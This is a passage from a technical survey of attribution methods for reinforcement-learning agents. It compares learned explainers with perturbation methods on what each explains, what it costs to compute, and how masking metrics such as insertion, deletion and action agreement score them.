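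Ordinary backpropagation can't train the explainer to do this, because it requires the derivative of the reward with respect to the mask. Calculating that derivative requires two others: how the action changes with the mask, and how the reward changes with the action. The policy network provides the first, but the environment doesn't provide the second. It returns only the reward for the action taken, not how a slightly different action would have changed it.

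Yang and colleagues therefore turn the explainer into an agent with its own reward. If a is the policy's action on the full state s, and ã is its action on the masked state, the explainer receives

$$\tilde r = -D\bigl(R(s,a),\, R(s,\tilde a)\bigr)$$

where R is the environment's reward and D is the distance between the two rewards. The best possible score is zero. They train the decoder with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. As in SSINet, a penalty limits the size of the mask. PPO still has to backpropagate through the frozen policy to reach the mask, so the researcher needs the policy's parameters as well as a simulator that can try two actions from the same state.

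Each training episode lasts one step, after which the environment resets. In a longer episode, slightly different steering would soon lead to different frames, and the two rewards would no longer come from the same state. Resetting after every step keeps the rewards comparable, but it means only the immediate reward can be matched.

This is a problem in games with rare rewards. Yang and colleagues report that only 1.36% of steps in Pong bring a nonzero reward. While the ball is halfway across the court, every move earns zero, so an empty mask matches the reward perfectly and has the smallest size penalty. Yang and colleagues present their Atari results as evidence that the method can handle rare rewards, and in Breakout the masks do mark the ball and the paddle. But matching one-step rewards does little to train the explainer to mark the ball until just before a point is won or lost.

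A K-step version looks further ahead. It compares the discounted rewards over K steps:

$$\tilde r^{K} = -D\bigl(G_K(s,a),\; G_K(s,\tilde a)\bigr)$$

Here G_K(s, a) is the discounted sum of the next K rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy on full frames. Only the first decision uses the mask, much as SVERL's outcome scores change the policy in only one state. With K = 10 in the Duckietown driving simulator, the masks still marked the white lines but extended further up the road.

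### The yellow line in Duckietown

The main evidence against action matching comes from Duckietown, a driving task where the road has a white line on each side and a yellow line in the middle. The agent earns reward for speed and for driving on the right side of the lane, and is penalised for obstacles and for leaving the road. Yang and colleagues trained an action-matching explainer like SSINet and an RL-in-RL explainer for the same policy. They then removed lines from the road and measured the policy's average return over 100 random seeds.

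| Line | Marked by action matching | Marked by RL-in-RL | Return without the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, middle | Yes | No | About the same |
| White, left | Yes | Only when no other line is visible | Slightly lower |
| White, right | Yes | Yes | Much lower |

RL-in-RL's masks agree well with these results. Yang and colleagues point out that the road has a constant width, so the right line is enough to locate the other lines. They conclude that the yellow line is redundant and that action matching should not have marked it.

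For further evidence, they trained a new policy on a road without the yellow line. They reasoned that its decisions could not depend on a line it had never seen. The action-matching explainer still marked the yellow line.

They also checked whether the training algorithm caused the difference. A variant of RL-in-RL used the same reinforcement learning procedure but rewarded the explainer for matching actions. Its masks included the yellow line too, so the difference seems to come from the target. The difference also persisted when they varied the size penalty.

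However, a line that doesn't affect the return can still affect the steering. The invented numbers below show how both explainers could be right about the same policy. Each loss is the squared error in steering or reward, plus 0.04 times the share of the frame kept.

| Mask | Share of frame kept | Steering | Reward | Action-matching loss | Reward-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three lines | 30% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
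| Right line only | 10% | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.0184 | 0.0041 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.0900 | 0.2500 |

If the full frame gives a steering value of 0.30 and a reward of 0.90, action matching selects all three lines and reward matching selects only the right line. The other two lines change the steering by 0.12, so the policy's output causally depends on them, but they hardly change the reward.

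Another measurement by Yang and colleagues suggests that something similar happens in Duckietown. They compared the policy's actions on masked and full frames over 500 steps. The actions differed more when they removed the yellow line and less when they added two extra yellow lines. They infer that the line helps the agent locate itself and so reproduce its exact actions. If so, the line does affect the steering, and "non-causal", one of their terms for this attention, is inaccurate. The evidence is indirect, though, because changing the road also gives the explainer unfamiliar frames.

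Removing one line at a time can also miss the importance of lines that carry overlapping information, as with the two hazard sensors. If the left and yellow lines both help the policy locate itself, the return might fall only when both are missing.

The retraining experiment has a different weakness because a network can react to something it never saw in training. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues painted black lines on simulated roads to test two trained driving networks. Some placements made the cars leave their lane or crash, and the attacks worked better on the network trained by reinforcement learning than on the one trained to imitate people. The network seems to have partly mistaken the lines for a curb or barrier. Boloor and colleagues searched for harmful placements, so an ordinary line may have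 a much smaller effect. A robot policy made a similar error in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), where adding objects to a scene led it to mistake a nearby object for the target plate.

A policy that has learned to follow white lines could easily respond to a yellow one. Alternatively, the explainer's decoder may mark anything that looks like a lane line, whether or not the policy responds to it. Yang and colleagues don't report whether the new explainer's training frames contained the yellow line, which would help distinguish these possibilities. A more direct test would compare the retrained policy's steering on the same frames with and without the line.

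Yang and colleagues concede that the features found by action matching help users predict what an agent will do. They compare the features found by reward matching to a safety boundary, meaning what the agent needs in order to perform as expected. They suggest using both.

### Explaining a sequence of decisions

An observation can also matter for later decisions. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with TSCI, a method from members of the group that developed SSINet. TSCI is based on Granger causality, the idea that a cause helps predict its later effects. Under TSCI's definition, a group of features causes a sequence of actions if the agent chooses better actions with those features than without them.

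Judging which actions are better would require knowing the best possible actions, which nobody does. Shi and colleagues avoid this with the triangle inequality. Hiding features can't move an action further from the best one than it moves it from the agent's original action. If the masked and original actions are identical, hiding the features has done no harm. The same argument applies to value estimates, which gives the loss

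$$L = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\Bigl[d\bigl(\pi(\tilde s_t),\pi(s_t)\bigr)+\alpha\,\lvert v(\tilde s_t)-v(s_t)\rvert\Bigr]+\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T}\lVert m_t\rVert_1$$

Here d is the distance between two action choices, v is the agent's value estimate, and the last term penalises large masks. For Atari, Shi and colleagues trained the explainer on 10,000 recorded episodes of 64 steps each.

TSCI therefore still matches actions, but over a whole recorded episode. The agent sees full frames when the episodes are recorded, so a wrong action on a masked frame never changes the frames that follow. For a policy without memory, each step in the sum could be a separate training example, and the loss is close to SSINet's with an added value term. For a recurrent agent, which has memory, hiding a car in one frame can change a later action. The value term adds some information about the future because it preserves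 the agent's estimate of its return.

The training loss is also looser than the causal definition it is based on. Under that definition, removing any selected feature must make the actions worse. Neither hazard sensor would qualify, but the training loss would keep one of them, so a TSCI mask is evidence that the selected features are sufficient, not that each is necessary.

Shi and colleagues compared TSCI with two objectives that treat each step separately. The agent maintained its average return with all three kinds of mask, but TSCI's masks kept its actions and value estimates closer to those of a normal run. These results come from seven evaluation episodes, and one of the measures is almost the same as TSCI's training loss.

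TSCI was more informative about the four stacked frames than SSINet, which gives them all the same mask. In the racing game Enduro, TSCI marked cars more strongly in the newest two frames than in the older two. Shi and colleagues tested the importance of each frame by blacking out parts of it while the agent played. Damaging any one of the three older frames made little difference, but damaging the newest three together nearly destroyed the agent's performance. The older frames seem to carry overlapping information about movement. When the researchers damaged only one of the newest two frames and trained a new explainer, its masks shifted towards earlier frames.

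### Following a robot to the end of its task

Perturbation methods can measure an input's later effects directly by changing the input and letting the agent continue. Kim and Park's IMPACT-VLA (September 2026), which also provided the measurements of overlapping inputs discussed earlier, does this with OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy that plans eight actions at a time. The policy's four inputs are a camera overlooking the scene, a wrist camera, readings of the robot's own position, and a written instruction.

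For each of 30 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, Kim and Park recorded one successful run. They divided each run into three to six phases at points where the robot's movements changed, and aligned the boundaries with the moments when the policy receives new input. A block is one of the policy's four inputs during one phase, so a task with five phases has 20 blocks.

They then restarted the task with some blocks intact and the others replaced, for example by an average camera image or an empty instruction. The robot acted on these inputs, and its next observations came from the resulting scene, not from the recording. The value of a set of blocks is the robot's chance of completing the task with only those blocks intact.

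Kim and Park estimated each block's Shapley value by adding the blocks in 128 random orders. For 20 blocks, this takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs for each type of replacement. In an artificial problem with known answers, 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03.

The most important input changed at least once between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In the group of tasks with different goals, the instruction mattered most in the early phases, while the wrist camera and position readings became more important later. Neither an attribution for one moment nor an average over the whole task would show this change.

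To compare IMPACT-VLA with simpler rankings, Kim and Park removed the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measured the loss of success. They also kept only those blocks and measured how much success remained. Higher scores are better on both tests:

| How the blocks were ranked | Removing top blocks | Keeping only top blocks |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Loss of success from removing one block | 0.780 | 0.017 |
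| Immediate change in action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

IMPACT-VLA clearly did better than single-step perturbation, which ranks blocks by the immediate change in action. On the first test, it had no clear advantage over removing one block at a time, so following the whole task may explain most of its gain there. Averaging over many combinations helped more on the second test, although five blocks were rarely enough to complete a task. Both tests measure task success, as do IMPACT-VLA's scores. The comparison therefore shows that an immediate change in movement is an imperfect guide to what the task requires, but it doesn't show that single-step scores are wrong about the movement itself.

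Some robots completed the task without returning to their original path. Kim and Park call it behavioural recovery when a later input brings the robot's hand back towards its original path, and functional recovery when the later input compensates for the missing input's effect on task success. Among pairs of inputs that appeared redundant, functional recovery occurred without behavioural recovery in 62.5% of cases. In these cases, the average distance from the original path grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres. They are real examples of Yang and colleagues' point that different actions can serve the same end. The exact rate should be treated with caution, because the criterion for functional recovery is closely related to the one used to identify the redundant pairs. The distance measure also includes delays, even if the robot later makes the same movements.

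Single-step tests can also make an input look less important than it is. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, studied simulated robot arms trained by imitation on noisy readings of an object's position. The policies learned to rely partly on the arm's own position, because human demonstrators had steered the arm towards the object. In one set of policies for picking up a can, a small change in the reading at a single step had 25% of the effect it had on a policy trained without noise. When the reading had a constant error throughout the attempt, the effect on where the arm tried to grasp rose to about 85%, because the arm had already moved towards the false position and its own position agreed with the faulty reading. The effect over a whole attempt was larger than the single-step effect in all 15 policies that passed Malili's preregistered checks.

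### Choosing a target

The choice of target depends on what someone wants to know about the agent.

| What should stay the same | Question it answers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The action | What does the policy need to see to act this way now? | SSINet, VisionMask |
| The immediate reward | What does it need to see to earn the same reward at this step? | RL-in-RL |
| The return after one altered decision | How does seeing a feature now affect later rewards? | K-step RL-in-RL, SVERL's outcome scores |
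| Actions and value estimates in a recorded episode | What does the agent need from recent frames to make the same decisions and predictions? | TSCI |
| Task success | Which inputs does the robot need, and during which phases? | IMPACT-VLA |

Explanations can also target the final reward or the agent's uncertainty about its return. StateMask, a learned explainer described in *RICE* (2024), selects time steps rather than features. It is trained to replace the agent's actions with random ones at the selected steps without changing the final reward, which identifies moments when the agent's choice matters little. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to explain how features affect that uncertainty about return.

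An engineer deciding which road markings to maintain should look at the return, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest giving priority to the right white line. An engineer who wants to know whether a badly painted yellow line could send the car off the road should start with the steering. A reward-matching mask may leave out the yellow line because the line makes no difference to the reward on a normal road, even if a misplaced one would be dangerous.

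## When is training an explainer cheaper than perturbing each state?

A learned explainer needs a lot of computation before it produces its first map and very little for each map after that. A perturbation method needs none in advance but repeats the same work for every state. Training is the cheaper choice once someone wants more maps than the break-even number

$$N^{*} = \frac{T}{c_p - c_l}$$

where T is the cost of training, c_p is the cost of one perturbation map and c_l is the cost of one learned map. If a learned map costs as much as a perturbation map, training never pays for itself.

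Counting all three costs in forward passes of the policy gives an answer that doesn't depend on the computer. On the Atari grid of Greydanus and colleagues, c_p is 256, one pass for each blurred patch. (The agent runs the original frame anyway in order to act.) Suppose the explainer has an encoder and a decoder, each about the size of the policy, so that c_l is 2. Suppose also that training goes ten times through 50,000 recorded states. Each example takes 3 passes to run the explainer and then the policy on the masked frame. Working backwards through them takes roughly another 3 if only the decoder is learning. Training then costs 50,000 × 10 × 6 = 3,000,000 passes, and

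$$N^{*} = \frac{3{,}000{,}000}{256 - 2} \approx 11{,}800$$

Atari agents commonly choose an action 15 times a second. If every decision needs a map, training an explainer takes less computation than perturbing each state once the agent has played for about 13 minutes.

### Changing the assumptions

The result varies enormously with the method and the network:

| Situation | c_p | c_l | T | Break-even (maps) |
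|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 256 | 2 | 3 million | 11,800 |
| Thirty rounds of training, as for SSINet | 256 | 2 | 9 million | 35,400 |
| 1,000 random masks per map | 1,000 | 2 | 3 million | 3,000 |
| Removing ten objects one at a time | 10 | 2 | 3 million | 375,000 |
| Explainer 100 times as costly to run as the policy | 256 | 100 | 150 million | 960,000 |

The last row is plausible. Zuo and colleagues' VisionMask explainer uses the deep segmentation network DeepLabv3, while one of the policies it explains, for a driving simulator, has only two convolutional layers. If running the explainer once took as much computation as running the policy 256 times, blurring patches would always take less than training and running the explainer.

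Training an explainer isn't worthwhile for a handful of disputed decisions. An investigator who wants maps for 20 decisions before a crash needs 5,120 passes, about 1/600 of the computation that training takes in the example. Even 10,000 random masks per decision, which would give much more precise scores, would take only 200,000 passes.

A large robot policy takes longer per pass but makes fewer decisions per second. Zhang and colleagues' measurements on π0.5 allow a rough estimate. A map with 100 masks took 5.18 seconds. Fine-tuning the policy took about 2 hours for 1,000 updates on batches of 64 examples, or 0.11 seconds per example. If an explainer trained at the same speed, ten rounds through 50,000 states would take almost 16 hours. The explainer would save about 5 seconds per map, so it would make up its training time after about 11,000 maps. The policy runs 2.5 times a second, so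 it makes that many decisions in about 75 minutes.

This estimate probably understates the compute needed to train the explainer. π0.5 builds each action in several refinement steps. Training an explainer to match the finished action would require backpropagating through all of them, whereas fine-tuning trains one step at a time. For 20 disputed robot decisions, perturbation takes less than two minutes.

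### Waiting time

Someone watching an agent live cares how long each map takes, as well as how much computation it uses. The altered copies of a state don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can process many of them at once. If all 256 blurred frames fit in one batch, the map could arrive almost as quickly as a single action, even though it still takes 256 passes through the network. A small Atari network might come close to this.

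A large policy uses the processor's full capacity with far fewer copies. One query to π0.5 takes 0.079 seconds, so 100 queries run one after another would take 7.9 seconds. Zhang and colleagues ran them in batches, which took 5.18 seconds, only about a third less. The time rose in proportion to the number of masks, from 2.59 seconds for 50 to 10.4 seconds for 200. The robot makes a new decision every 0.4 seconds, so it makes about a dozen more before a map with 100 masks is ready.

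More processors would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues can also compute a map only every few steps and interpolate the maps in between, which saves queries but can miss a brief change in what the robot relies on. As future work, they suggest doing the random masking offline and training a component that scores the image in a single run, which would turn their method into a learned explainer.

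Training an explainer is slow, but it happens before anyone needs an attribution map. An explainer can therefore be the right choice for a live display even if it never produces enough maps to save as much computation as its training used.

### Measured costs

The most complete measurements come from image classifiers. Jethani and colleagues timed FastSHAP and several alternatives on one graphics processor with two collections of pictures. Training took 11.6 hours on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and 2.4 hours on Imagenette, which has 9,469. Once trained, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds. Dividing the training time by the time saved per image gives these break-even points:

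| Alternative | Time per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | Break-even, CIFAR-10 | Break-even, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 454 minutes | 1,500 images | 130 images |
| DeepSHAP | 5.4 minutes | 130,000 images | 25,000 images |
| Grad-CAM | 0.4 minutes | 2 million images | 560,000 images |

Training FastSHAP soon saves computation overall if the alternative is heavy sampling. On tabular data, FastSHAP takes at least 200 times less computation than sampling methods, not counting training. Training it hardly ever saves computation if a gradient method would be enough, such as DeepSHAP, a faster approximation of Shapley values that works backwards through the network, or Grad-CAM, which computes a heatmap from the network's gradients.

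*Learn to Rank* reports break-even points, again for a classifier. Training its explainer took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. With training time included, the explainer needed about 1,000 maps to become quicker overall than a method that optimises a separate mask for each image, and about 14,000 and 19,000 maps to beat two faster methods. Halving the number of perturbation steps in training cut the time to about 2 hours with only a small loss of quality.

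Timings for policies are less complete. Zuo and colleagues report 0.68 hours for ten rounds of training on 7,754 states from Super Mario Bros., or about 32 milliseconds per state in each round. They don't give the hardware or the time per map. If each learned map took half a second less than perturbation, the time saved would match the training time after about 4,900 maps, or about 24,500 if the saving were a tenth of a second.

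*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) timed seven attribution methods on a desktop computer. For Lunar Lander, a game with 8 features, every method took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation, so training an explainer could save little time. Because eight features have only 256 subsets, exact Shapley values with a fixed reference value need no more queries than a blurred-patch map in Atari.

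The differences were much larger for the basketball game Dunk City Dynasty, which has 520 features. A version of LIME and a method that combines gradients with Shapley values each took around 10 seconds per explanation, while TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds. TabularSHAP trains a set of decision trees to imitate the policy and then computes Shapley values for the trees. It also requires training in advance, but its scores describe the trees rather than the policy itself. Xiong and colleagues don't report how long the trees take to train. If each explanation is 10 seconds faster, 360 explanations would make up for an hour of training.

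On Breakout, DeepSHAP was the fastest of five methods, at 0.234 seconds per frame. Xiong and colleagues show the times for Greydanus and colleagues' method and SARFA only in a chart. Measuring the break-even point for a policy would require the training time, the time per learned map and the time per perturbation map on the same machine. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Zuo and colleagues report all three.

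### Costs outside the formula

Training an explainer requires collecting states first. At 15 decisions a second, 50,000 states take 56 minutes of play, which a simulator can speed up. π0.5 makes 2.5 decisions a second, so collecting as many states takes more than five and a half hours, and a physical robot can't run faster than real time. A smaller collection may be enough, since FastSHAP still scored better than most of the alternatives when Jethani and colleagues trained it on a quarter of the Imagenette images.

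Choosing the settings can take more computation than the final training run. Researchers have to retrain the explainer for each size penalty, so testing five values in the Atari example raises the break-even point from 11,800 maps to 59,000. Zuo and colleagues compared three target areas, four reference values and three network designs for VisionMask. Perturbation methods also have settings, such as patch size and blur, but researchers can test a new value on ten states with 2,560 passes.

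Most explainers also need the policy's gradients, and computing them takes memory because the processor has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass. Zhang and colleagues used about 90 GB to fine-tune π0.5, although they updated only a small set of added parameters.

Each new policy requires training a new explainer. Comparing ten versions of an Atari agent would take ten explainers, or 30 million passes in total under the original assumptions. The same computation could produce about 11,700 perturbation maps for each version.

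Each learned map can be checked with 20 queries to see whether the highlighted features really affect the action. This raises the break-even point only slightly, to 12,800.

### How training grows with the problem

Computing exact Shapley values takes twice as much work with each extra feature, so a learned explainer is useful for large problems only if the work of training it grows more slowly. Beechey and Şimşek tested this for FastSVERL in Hypercube, a grid world with an adjustable number of dimensions. A cube with n dimensions and side length l has n features and lⁿ states. For example, 64 states can form an 8 × 8 square with two features or a 4 × 4 × 4 cube with three.

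They counted the updates to a network's parameters needed to reach a loss of 0.01. With the number of features fixed, the number of updates grew roughly as a power of the number of states. With the number of states fixed, adding features made little difference. They concluded that the amount of training needed depends on the number of states rather than the number of features. The characteristic model needed more updates than the Shapley model. They suggest this is because it has to cover all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features in each state, whereas the Shapley model gives only n scores.

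The larger Mastermind games seem to contradict this result:

| Game | Features | States, at least | Characteristic model | Shapley model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind-443 | 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million updates | 0.73 million updates |
| Mastermind-453 | 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million updates | 0.78 million updates |
| Mastermind-463 | 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million updates | 0.71 million updates |

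The number of states grows about 6,500-fold from the first game to the last, but the total number of updates stays close to 1.9 million. One likely reason is that a trained agent visits only a tiny fraction of the possible boards. The stopping rules also differ, since training ended when the loss reached a fixed target in Hypercube and when it settled in Mastermind. A settled loss doesn't guarantee accurate Shapley values, so the same number of updates could give less accurate scores in the larger games.

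The totals in the table are for explaining the probability of an action. Outcome scores take more computation because they need an extra value network, which Beechey and Şimşek trained for as many updates as the agent itself.

They did not record running times, so these counts can't be converted into hours. At 1,000 updates a second, 1.9 million updates would take about half an hour; at 100 a second, it would take more than five hours. The variant that skips the characteristic model would avoid most of the updates if it can find matching states.

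### When the policy keeps learning

If the policy changes, training a new explainer is worthwhile only if enough decisions need maps before the next change. In the Atari example, a policy updated every hour makes 54,000 decisions between updates, which is enough to justify a new explainer if all of them need maps. A policy updated every ten minutes makes only 9,000, which is too few. Perturbation methods need no retraining because they always query the current policy.

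Continuing to train the old explainer takes less computation than starting again. Beechey and Şimşek trained a deep Q-network agent on the smallest Mastermind game and updated the explanation models alongside it, with 1, 2, 10 or 50 explanation updates for every agent update. They measured the error in the Shapley values for the agent's estimated return.

All the runs began with a low error, but only because an untrained agent's estimates hardly depend on the features. The correct scores are therefore near zero, and so are the outputs of an untrained Shapley model. In the runs with 1 or 2 explanation updates, the error rose sharply when the agent's return was climbing steeply and its policy was changing fastest. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed relatively low throughout.

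The explanations were therefore least reliable when the agent was learning most, which is when a developer might most want them. Avoiding the spikes takes a lot of computation. With 10 explanation updates per agent update, an agent that trains for 100,000 updates needs a million explanation updates. The ratio made little difference to explanations of behaviour in the small grid world, where the errors were already low.

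Joint training also has to use data from earlier versions of the policy, which visited different states. Beechey and Şimşek correct for this with importance weighting, which multiplies the loss for each recorded example by

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(s_t, a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t, a_t)}$$

Here π is the current policy and π_t is the version that took action a_t in state s_t. If π_t chose the action with probability 0.2 and π would choose it with probability 0.8, the example counts four times as much.

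On the smallest Mastermind game, weighting the old data reduced the error, but fresh data from the final policy worked better. In the grid world, raw weights gave worse results than no weights. Dividing the weights in each batch by their sum fixed this and gave the best results with old data. Limiting how far a weight could move from 1, a common way to stabilise training, increased the error.

The weights are only approximate because they compare the actions the two policies choose, while the correct weights depend on how often the current policy reaches each state. Suppose the old policy often entered a room that the current policy never enters. If both policies would choose the same action in that room, examples from it keep a weight of 1, although the correct weight is 0. Weighting also can't add states that are missing from the old data. When running the environment takes little time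 or compute, recording new states with the current policy avoids both problems.

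## Which family scores better in direct comparisons?

Learned explainers usually score higher than perturbation methods on the same policy, sometimes by a wide margin. Nearly all of these scores come from masking tests, in which researchers hide parts of a frame according to each method's attribution map and record what the policy then does. A map can score well or badly on these tests for reasons that have little to do with which pixels the policy relies on.

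### Five scores for the same map

Suppose a Pong frame has four parts: the ball, the agent's paddle, the opponent and a wall. The policy chooses "up" with probability 0.9 on the full frame. The probability is 0.6 with the ball but not the paddle, 0.5 with the paddle but not the ball, and 0.2 with neither. The opponent and the wall have no effect. Here are the scores for three invented maps:

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
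|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Paddle | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Opponent | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Same action on masked frame** | Yes | No | No |
| **Insertion area** (higher is better) | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.45 |
| **Deletion area** (lower is better) | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.65 |
| **Sparseness** (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| **Instability** (lower is better) | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

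Action agreement is how often the policy still picks its original action after the frame is blended with a reference value, using the map as a mask. Map 1 keeps most of the ball and the paddle, so the policy still moves up. Map 2 keeps only about a tenth of each, so the policy's input is almost all background.

Insertion starts from a fully masked frame and restores its parts in order, highest score first, as in Huber and colleagues' tests. For map 1, the probability of "up" goes to 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which averages 0.825. With thousands of pixels, this average is close to the area under the curve. Deletion starts from the full frame and removes parts in the same order. The probability falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which averages 0.275.

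Sparseness is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every pixel has the same score and approaches 1 if a single pixel has the entire total. Map 3 is as sparse as map 1, although it marks the wrong things.

To measure stability, Zuo and colleagues used the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the map relative to the change in the frame:

$$\hat L(s) = \max_{s'} \frac{\lVert m(s) - m(s') \rVert}{\lVert s - s' \rVert}$$

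where s′ ranges over slightly altered copies of s. If a change of size 0.02 in the frame lowers the ball's score in map 1 from 0.9 to 0.8, the estimate is 0.1 / 0.02 = 5. The same relative change in map 2 gives 0.5. Dividing every score by ten therefore makes a map look ten times as stable, unless the tester first puts all maps on the same scale.

Maps 1 and 2 rank the parts identically, so they get the same insertion and deletion scores, but only one of them works as a mask.

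### VisionMask against five other methods

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with four perturbation methods and with the learned explainer of Stalder and colleagues. They used six environments: Super Mario Bros., three Atari games, the shooting game VizDoom and a highway driving simulator. The table gives action agreement, in percent, on between 969 and 1,993 test states per environment:

| Method | Mario | Enduro | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | VizDoom | Highway |
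|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask (learned) | 95.9 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| Stalder and colleagues (learned) | 92.2 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 97.6 | 84.2 | 95.0 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 90.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| LIME | 78.7 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 84.5 | 72.1 | 77.8 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 27.9 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 76.1 | 97.6 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 16.9 | 27.4 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 75.2 | 92.7 |

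VisionMask has the highest agreement in every environment. It leads SARFA by 79 points on Mario, but its lead on Highway is only half a point, or about 10 of the 1,993 test states.

Mario has seven actions, so picking one at random would match the policy about 14% of the time. Greydanus and colleagues' method and SARFA barely do better than that, mostly because their maps are being used in a way their designers didn't intend. Their scores measure how much altering one small region changes the output. A score of 0.1 means that altering the region has little effect, not that a tenth of the pixel is enough for the policy. Using such a map as a mask can wipe out most of the frame, as with map 2.

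The numbers fit this explanation. In the first three games, the two methods' results differ by at most half a point, although their maps aren't the same. The policy may have received an almost blank frame in both cases and fallen back on the same default action. The table doesn't include results for a completely blank frame, which would show whether this happened.

VisionMask has the opposite advantage, because its training raises the probability of the chosen action on the masked frame, which is nearly what agreement measures. High agreement on test states shows that the training worked and generalized to unseen frames, but it is weak evidence that perturbation methods mark the wrong pixels.

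RISE did well on agreement with maps that Zuo and colleagues say hold little information. Its sparseness was never above 2%, so its maps gave almost every pixel the same score. The policy still kept its action on 80.5% of Mario frames masked with them. A nearly uniform mask fades the whole frame towards the background, and a policy can often still recognise a faded frame.

RISE also had the best stability in all six environments. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to their test, which creates neighbouring frames with the same kind of perturbation that RISE uses. A simpler explanation may be that a map that is flat everywhere cannot change much. LIME's all-or-nothing maps, by contrast, were the sparsest in five environments and the least stable in all six.

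### Keeping pixels and removing them

Insertion and deletion are fairer to perturbation methods because they depend only on the order of the pixels. The next table compares VisionMask with the best of the four perturbation methods in each environment, which favours perturbation. All figures are percentages.

| Environment | Insertion, VisionMask | Insertion, best perturbation | Deletion, VisionMask | Deletion, best perturbation |
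|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 67.6 | 38.0 (RISE) | 20.4 | 18.9 (RISE) |
| Enduro | 41.2 | 39.1 (RISE) | 32.9 | 33.3 (SARFA) |
| Seaquest | 34.3 | 29.0 (RISE) | 6.4 | 7.6 (SARFA) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 62.8 | 45.7 (RISE) | 17.0 | 18.8 (SARFA) |
| VizDoom | 18.1 | 17.4 (SARFA) | 14.2 | 14.6 (RISE) |
| Highway | 25.8 | 25.6 (SARFA) | 19.8 | 20.0 (LIME, RISE) |

VisionMask has a large lead on insertion in Mario and Ms. Pac-Man and a small one elsewhere. On deletion it wins five times out of six, by less than 2 points each time, and loses to RISE on Mario. The results have no error bars, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

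*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) helps explain the difference between the two columns. It sorts eight common scores by the claim about the model that each one tests. Insertion tests retained support, so a map scores well if the selected features are enough to keep the output high. Deletion tests dependence, so a map scores well if disturbing the selected features changes the output. By the same logic, action agreement tests retained support.

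Shanklin and colleagues also show that these two kinds of score can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, in a variant of the two hazard sensors, suppose the probability of braking starts at 0.1, rises by 0.5 if at least one of sensors A and B is on, and rises by another 0.3 if a third sensor, C, is on. All three are on, so the probability is 0.9.

| Explanation | Probability with only this sensor | Probability without it |
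|---|---|---|
| "It braked because of A" | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| "It braked because of C" | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A is the better explanation if the test measures what a sensor can support alone, and C is better if it measures what happens without the sensor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither score is the correct measure of faithfulness in general, and that a tester has to justify the choice of score based on the explanation's purpose.

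VisionMask clearly finds regions that are enough to preserve the action. There is much weaker evidence that the policy depends on these regions more than on the ones perturbation methods find. This fits how VisionMask was trained. Both of its main losses concern the kept region, and the loss on the discarded region made almost no difference.

The advantage also does not extend to learned explainers as a family. In five of the six environments, at least one perturbation method beat Stalder and colleagues' explainer on deletion. On insertion, their explainer beat all four perturbation methods in four environments but lost to RISE in Enduro and to methods including SARFA in Highway.

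### How much the settings matter

Scores also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Zuo and colleagues repeated the Mario experiment with four reference values:

| Reference value | Insertion | Deletion | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 67.5 | 20.4 | 62.3 |
| Black | 51.7 | 16.8 | 28.5 |
| Average colour of the dataset | 54.5 | 18.2 | 45.5 |
| Blur | 56.9 | 25.0 | 56.6 |

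Changing the reference value from background to black lowers VisionMask's insertion score by almost 16 points but improves its deletion score. The training and testing formulas use the same reference value, so the experiment presumably changed both, and the table can't show which change mattered. Either way, VisionMask is trained on the kind of frame that the insertion test later uses, while a perturbation method that blurs or blackens patches isn't fitted to frames filled with Mario's sky.

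The choice of segmentation network also matters. Replacing DeepLabv3 with either of two alternatives lowered insertion from 67.5 to about 57, while deletion improved slightly, from 20.4 to about 19.6. With the preferred target area of 0.1, VisionMask's insertion score on Mario is 67.6 in the main comparison but 57.0 in the experiment on mask size, for no obvious reason. Even the lower score beats RISE's 38.0, but the ten-point gap between two results for what seems to be the same method is larger than VisionMask's insertion lead in four of the six environments.

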